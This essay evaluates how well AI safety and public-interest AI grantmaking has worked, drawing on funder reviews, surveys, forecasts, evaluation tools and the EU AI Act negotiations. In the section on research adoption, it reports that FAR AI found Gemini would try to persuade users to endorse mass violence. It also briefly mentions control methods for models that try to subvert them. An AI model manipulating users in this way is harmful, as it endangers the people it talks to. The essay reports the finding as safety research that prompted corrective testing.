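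The review of 2023 credited Open Philanthropy with a "(sometimes modest)" role in some of that year's most important developments. It said the funder's early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks and to first steps against them. That is very likely true, but it would be hard to refute even if it were false, because ChatGPT did so much to raise awareness in the same period.

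In the March 2025 review, Alexander Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical research. It had also gone years without anyone on its staff clearly responsible for the security of AI models, such as protecting them from theft, although it had recognised early that this mattered. He called progress on policy in 2024 disappointing. He had not predicted how strongly opponents of safety rules would organise, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked them through avoidable mistakes.

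Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at the organisation, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, but said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. If he is right, faster spending would have achieved less than the word "slow" implies, unless staff had also helped to create the projects. Another donor group, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some technical work, which further reduces the harm done by the delay.

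Berger's letter of March 2026 shows how uneven the evidence is across causes. He admits that he had struggled for years to put the organisation's record into words. Coefficient Giving now says that its grants for proven health programmes have saved more than 100,000 lives, and that in AI it "jumpstarted the field". The health figure is an estimate, but it rests on trials that compared treated and untreated people, and nobody can run such a trial on the field of AI safety.

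These reviews are more candid than most foundations' annual reports. But apart from the remark about provoking opponents, Open Philanthropy mostly admits to having done too little of what it already believed in. It would take more candour to ask whether a large grant, such as the $30 million for OpenAI, had made matters worse.

### Who checks from outside?

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity, and is funded by these members and other donors. Its researcher Tom Barnes, who had spent part of 2024 on secondment to the British government as an AI policy expert, wrote a 140-page technical report on advanced AI. In Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, he concludes that companies are racing without enough caution, governments are poorly equipped to respond, and donors should step in. He recommends four organisations,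 one for each of his priorities: FAR AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

This research is about where the next dollar should go, so it depends more on a theory of the problem than on past results. One reader of the forum version of Founders Pledge's announcement disputed that theory. Barnes had argued that AI companies take too much risk because the harm falls on other people. The reader replied that an existential catastrophe would kill the developers too, and that the real problem is that nobody can predict what widespread AI will do. If Barnes is right, donors should support taxes or rules, whereas if the reader is right, they should fund research. The reader is right to separate the two problems, but a company can be unable to predict what AI will do and also willing to risk other people's lives, so the objection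 weakens the case for rules without removing it.

Other assessors have closer financial ties to the funders. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that encourages people to become grantmakers, discloses that Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder, the author's former employer and the source of some of the interviews. The charity was right to disclose this, but the guide's advice about the profession still comes from people funded by Coefficient Giving, the profession's largest employer.

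A newer approach is to forecast what a donation would change. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* covers 18 public AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026, each with no money, some money and full funding. The difference between the forecasts is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual impact. For example, if a project has an 8 per cent chance of success without a grant and 12 per cent with one (invented figures), the grant adds four percentage points to its chance of success.

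FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* counts only results that someone can check. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, that means a sitting member of a parliament signing a public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, it means a leading company or a government institute recording that it used them in an official evaluation. Passing citations and social media attention do not count. This method leaves out community spaces and awareness-raising projects, and it misses influence that is not made public. One project was marked down slightly because laboratories are reluctant to name the outside tools they use, so a tool could prevent an accident without being counted as a success.

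The fullest account of public-interest grantmaking is the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023). In April 2023, sixteen grantees described their own work, and the fund, which had paid for it, compiled their answers, so both the grantees and their funder were assessing themselves. The fund also commissioned three outside authors, Fieke Jansen, Julia Reinhardt and Susan Morgan, to write *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* 18 months after the fund began. They consulted campaigners, AI and policy specialists, and American and European funders. *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?* is about strategy, however, and consultation is better for finding out what a field wants than what a grant caused.

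The evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund by Etulain and colleagues comes closer to an independent audit than any of these, because outside consultants examined a whole programme near its end. However, the fund's administrator hired them, and an evaluator cannot make up for a programme's failure to define its aim at the start.

### People and institutions

Growth in the field is the best documented result. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, the training programme for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who cites these figures, discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

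Such a low admission rate makes the alumni figure hard to interpret. People who can win a place might well have found a job in the field without it. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed out would help show how much MATS added.

To find out how well grantmaking had worked, Open Philanthropy asked people how they had entered the field. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the survey, held in autumn 2020, of people involved or interested in improving the long-term future, by no means all of them in AI. It was by invitation only, mostly for people whom staff or their advisers knew and expected to do unusually valuable work, and no question had more than 217 answers. The survey asked about 34 books, organisations and groups, and organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit. University groups received much more credit than other local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge,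 Stanford and Harvard alone received roughly half of the credit given to groups of any kind.

Credit was spread much more evenly across recruiting efforts than Rose's team had thought it might be. They had considered it plausible that a handful would prove more than 100 times as influential as the rest. This somewhat weakens the case for hits-based giving, at least in recruitment, where funding many decent programmes may work about as well as searching for a single outstanding one.

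A second survey followed in 2023. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that when respondents were asked to list their four biggest influences without prompting, 60 per cent named at least one programme that Open Philanthropy's field-building team was then funding.

| Influence named in the top four | Share of 329 respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
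| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS (then still young) | 2% |

Asya works on the team whose grants the survey was meant to evaluate, and thinks this kind of work is badly underrated. The results make it hard to argue that careers are too chaotic for programmes to influence, but the 60 per cent figure does not measure counterfactual impact. The data consist almost entirely of success stories, as Rose acknowledged of the first survey, and leave out people whom a university group bored or repelled. The funder also invited people it knew, who were more likely than others to have passed through programmes it paid for.

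One of Asya's own examples shows the problem. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception. Someone gave him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and he took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022 and took part in MATS in early 2023. The person who gave him the book, the fund and MATS can all claim some credit for Apollo. But he had been preparing for years before the fund or MATS supported him, so they probably brought him into full-time safety work sooner rather than changing his direction.

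Academic prestige has been a less reliable guide. In 2020 Ryan Carey, commenting on the review that Gertler reposted, complained that Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students rewarded excellence and paid little attention to whether the research concerned AI risk. In his own work on AI risk, he had come across only a few papers by the fellows, and he suspected that brilliant students in other areas would take the money and continue their existing research. Someone who worked on the programme replied that it was a community, built slowly over several years. That may be so, but the reply postponed judgement on whether the fellowships worked. Carey welcomed a later scheme that gave more weight to what applicants planned to do.

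The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was among the strongest influences in the 2020 survey. It closed in April 2024, after its faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising for several years. Donors were still interested and its ideas were more prominent than ever, but a grant could not fix its dependence on a university department that no longer wanted it. Much of its work survived elsewhere, partly because GovAI, which had begun inside the institute, had already become independent. Funding the institute therefore looks like a failure if success means that the organisation survives, but quite good if it means that former staff are still working on the same problems.

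Funders may not always be right to pay for more people to join the field. In the comments on another copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one reader who expects AI to match top researchers by 2028 would already spend less on attracting beginners, because they might not become useful by then. Another replied that little of the field's influence comes from research, and that newcomers can learn faster with AI's help. The first reader's argument is a strong reason not to fund a five-year doctorate, but it has little force against a three-month course that moves an experienced engineer or civil servant into the field.

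### Research that other people use

Adoption by people outside the field's own circle is a harder standard for research to meet, and by that standard tests of dangerous AI abilities are among the donors' clearest successes. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million in 2024, about half of that year's technical grants, on better measures of what AI agents can do. Cybench, from Percy Liang's group at Stanford, tests skill at cyberattacks, and LAB-Bench tests skill at laboratory biology. Coefficient Giving reports that evaluators use both to check leading models before release. It also points to Redwood Research's methods for keeping a model under control even if the model tries to subvert them, which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have adopted.

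FAR AI's work is one of the few grant-funded safety projects with a measurable before-and-after effect. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), FAR AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation, and Gemini's compliance on those topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

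Founders Pledge reported that result when it announced $500,000 for FAR AI's next round of tests, so the result is evidence for the choice of grantee but not yet for the effect of the new money. FAR AI's several earlier funders have a better claim to credit for it. In the same batch, Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition. The US government's AI testing centre had adopted the coalition's common format for test results.

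Adopting a test does not by itself make a model safe, because a company can run the test, publish a worrying score and release the model anyway. Founders Pledge warns that legal requirements without good tests produce only the appearance of safety. The same can happen with good tests if a bad result has no consequences for the company.

The researchers themselves announced the plainest failure. At the end of 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported that the main line of research it had begun in 2017, much of it secret, had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support for the institute in 2019. In January 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical work, which it thought very unlikely to solve alignment in time.

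A hits-based funder expects such failures, and an institute that admits one saves other people from repeating it. The secrecy did more harm, because outsiders could neither build on the research nor point out sooner that it was not making progress. But according to the 2023 survey, the writing of Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, drew almost as many people towards the field as all the effective altruism conferences did. Donors who judged the institute by its theorems would have missed its largest effect.

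### Laws and company practices

The European Union's AI Act is the biggest legal change that public-interest donors can claim a part in. Grantees of the European AI & Society Fund coordinated a coalition on the Act, and in June 2023 the European Parliament adopted many of their positions. European Digital Rights, one of the coordinators, told the fund that without the coalition "there wouldn't be any of the achievements". Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, publicly acknowledged that the campaigns had helped to bring facial recognition into the negotiations. His statement is stronger evidence than that of European Digital Rights because he was not a grantee.

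But the fund published its report in October 2023, before Parliament had negotiated the final text with the member states, and that text scaled back several of the gains.

| Practice | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Banned | Police may use it for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack |
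| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, at borders, at work and in education | Banned at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Predictive policing | Banned | Banned only where a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |

An evaluation that ended in 2023 would have overstated the campaign's result, and one based only on the final text would miss how much weaker that text might have been without the campaign. The grantees themselves reported that the Council, where the member states negotiate, was opaque and closed to them, and that police and security agencies lobbied hard for exemptions. The grantees also failed to win an outright ban on the use of these technologies against migrants.

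A much smaller success is easier to attribute to a grant. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used its grant to hire a technology fellow, and it noticed technical errors in the European Commission's instructions to the bodies that write AI standards. The errors could have let developers use the wrong measures of performance, and the Commission corrected them. According to the fund, no other organisation had raised the errors, so they would probably have remained without the council's work.

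A law can be weakened after it passes. ECNL's *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), commissioned by the European AI & Society Fund, warned that enforcement would decide whether the EU's AI Act had any practical effect. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus (IIEA, *The Transition to a New Digital Policy Agenda*). Much of the Act had not yet taken effect, and the fund's *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) told donors that the proposals threatened safeguards the fund had spent years supporting.

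Safety funders have also had setbacks. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess risks before releasing a model, and the US Senate's well-publicised forums on AI led to no significant law that year. Open Philanthropy noted that the first version of the Californian bill helped turn some thoughtful and influential people against regulation. California passed SB 53, which had lighter requirements, a year later. A funder could see the veto as a failure, or as a damaging early step towards SB 53.

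By 2026 governments were moving faster. In June President Trump ordered agencies to test leading models for cyberattack skills before release, with up to 30 days of early access, and the EU's AI Office was due to gain powers in August to enforce the EU's rules on such models. Founders Pledge concludes that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". If so, donors deserve little credit for getting governments to act, and their grants should be judged by whether officials had good tests and trained people ready when governments did act. The claim that grants helped officials prepare is more modest than the claim that they won a law, and more believable. This preparation can also be lost. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, because it feared that a less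 interested government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build.

### Two standards of success

Safety funders usually ask whether a grant added capable people or useful tools to a field that might prevent a catastrophe. Public-interest funders ask who gained a say in decisions and which rules changed. The European AI & Society Fund's first indicator is that more organisations, and more varied ones, understand AI and bring evidence from the people it affects into politics. Its *Annual report 2025* counts 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, and stresses that more than half of the fund's grantees work on social or environmental justice.

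Those numbers describe who took part, though the fund's own records suggest that they rise along with grantees' ability. In the European AI & Society Fund's *European AI Fund summary of mid-term reporting*, grantees from its 2020 call said they had trouble formulating specific policy demands. By 2023, its grantees were winning particular amendments. But a varied coalition can win a right that hardly anyone uses, and the fund has not measured whether a migrant at the Greek border or a claimant whom an algorithm flags for fraud is now treated any better.

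Safety funders can say how many people work in the field, but seldom who benefits if those people join the companies whose products caused the worry. Asya reports that the survey's respondents included employees of AI laboratories, and one of her success stories is about a man who went on to work at OpenAI. Whether his career lowers the risk depends on what he does there and how much the company listens to him, which a survey of influences doesn't measure. Safety funders also don't usually ask whether the people a safeguard would affect want it, while a public-interest funder would treat that as part of the result.

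Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Grantees of the European fund campaigned for a right to complain about an AI system, so the fund could count the complaints and record what regulators do with them. A safety funder could publish its staff's forecasts for each large grant, including those that proved wrong, once the dates they cover have passed. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers have recorded such forecasts for years.
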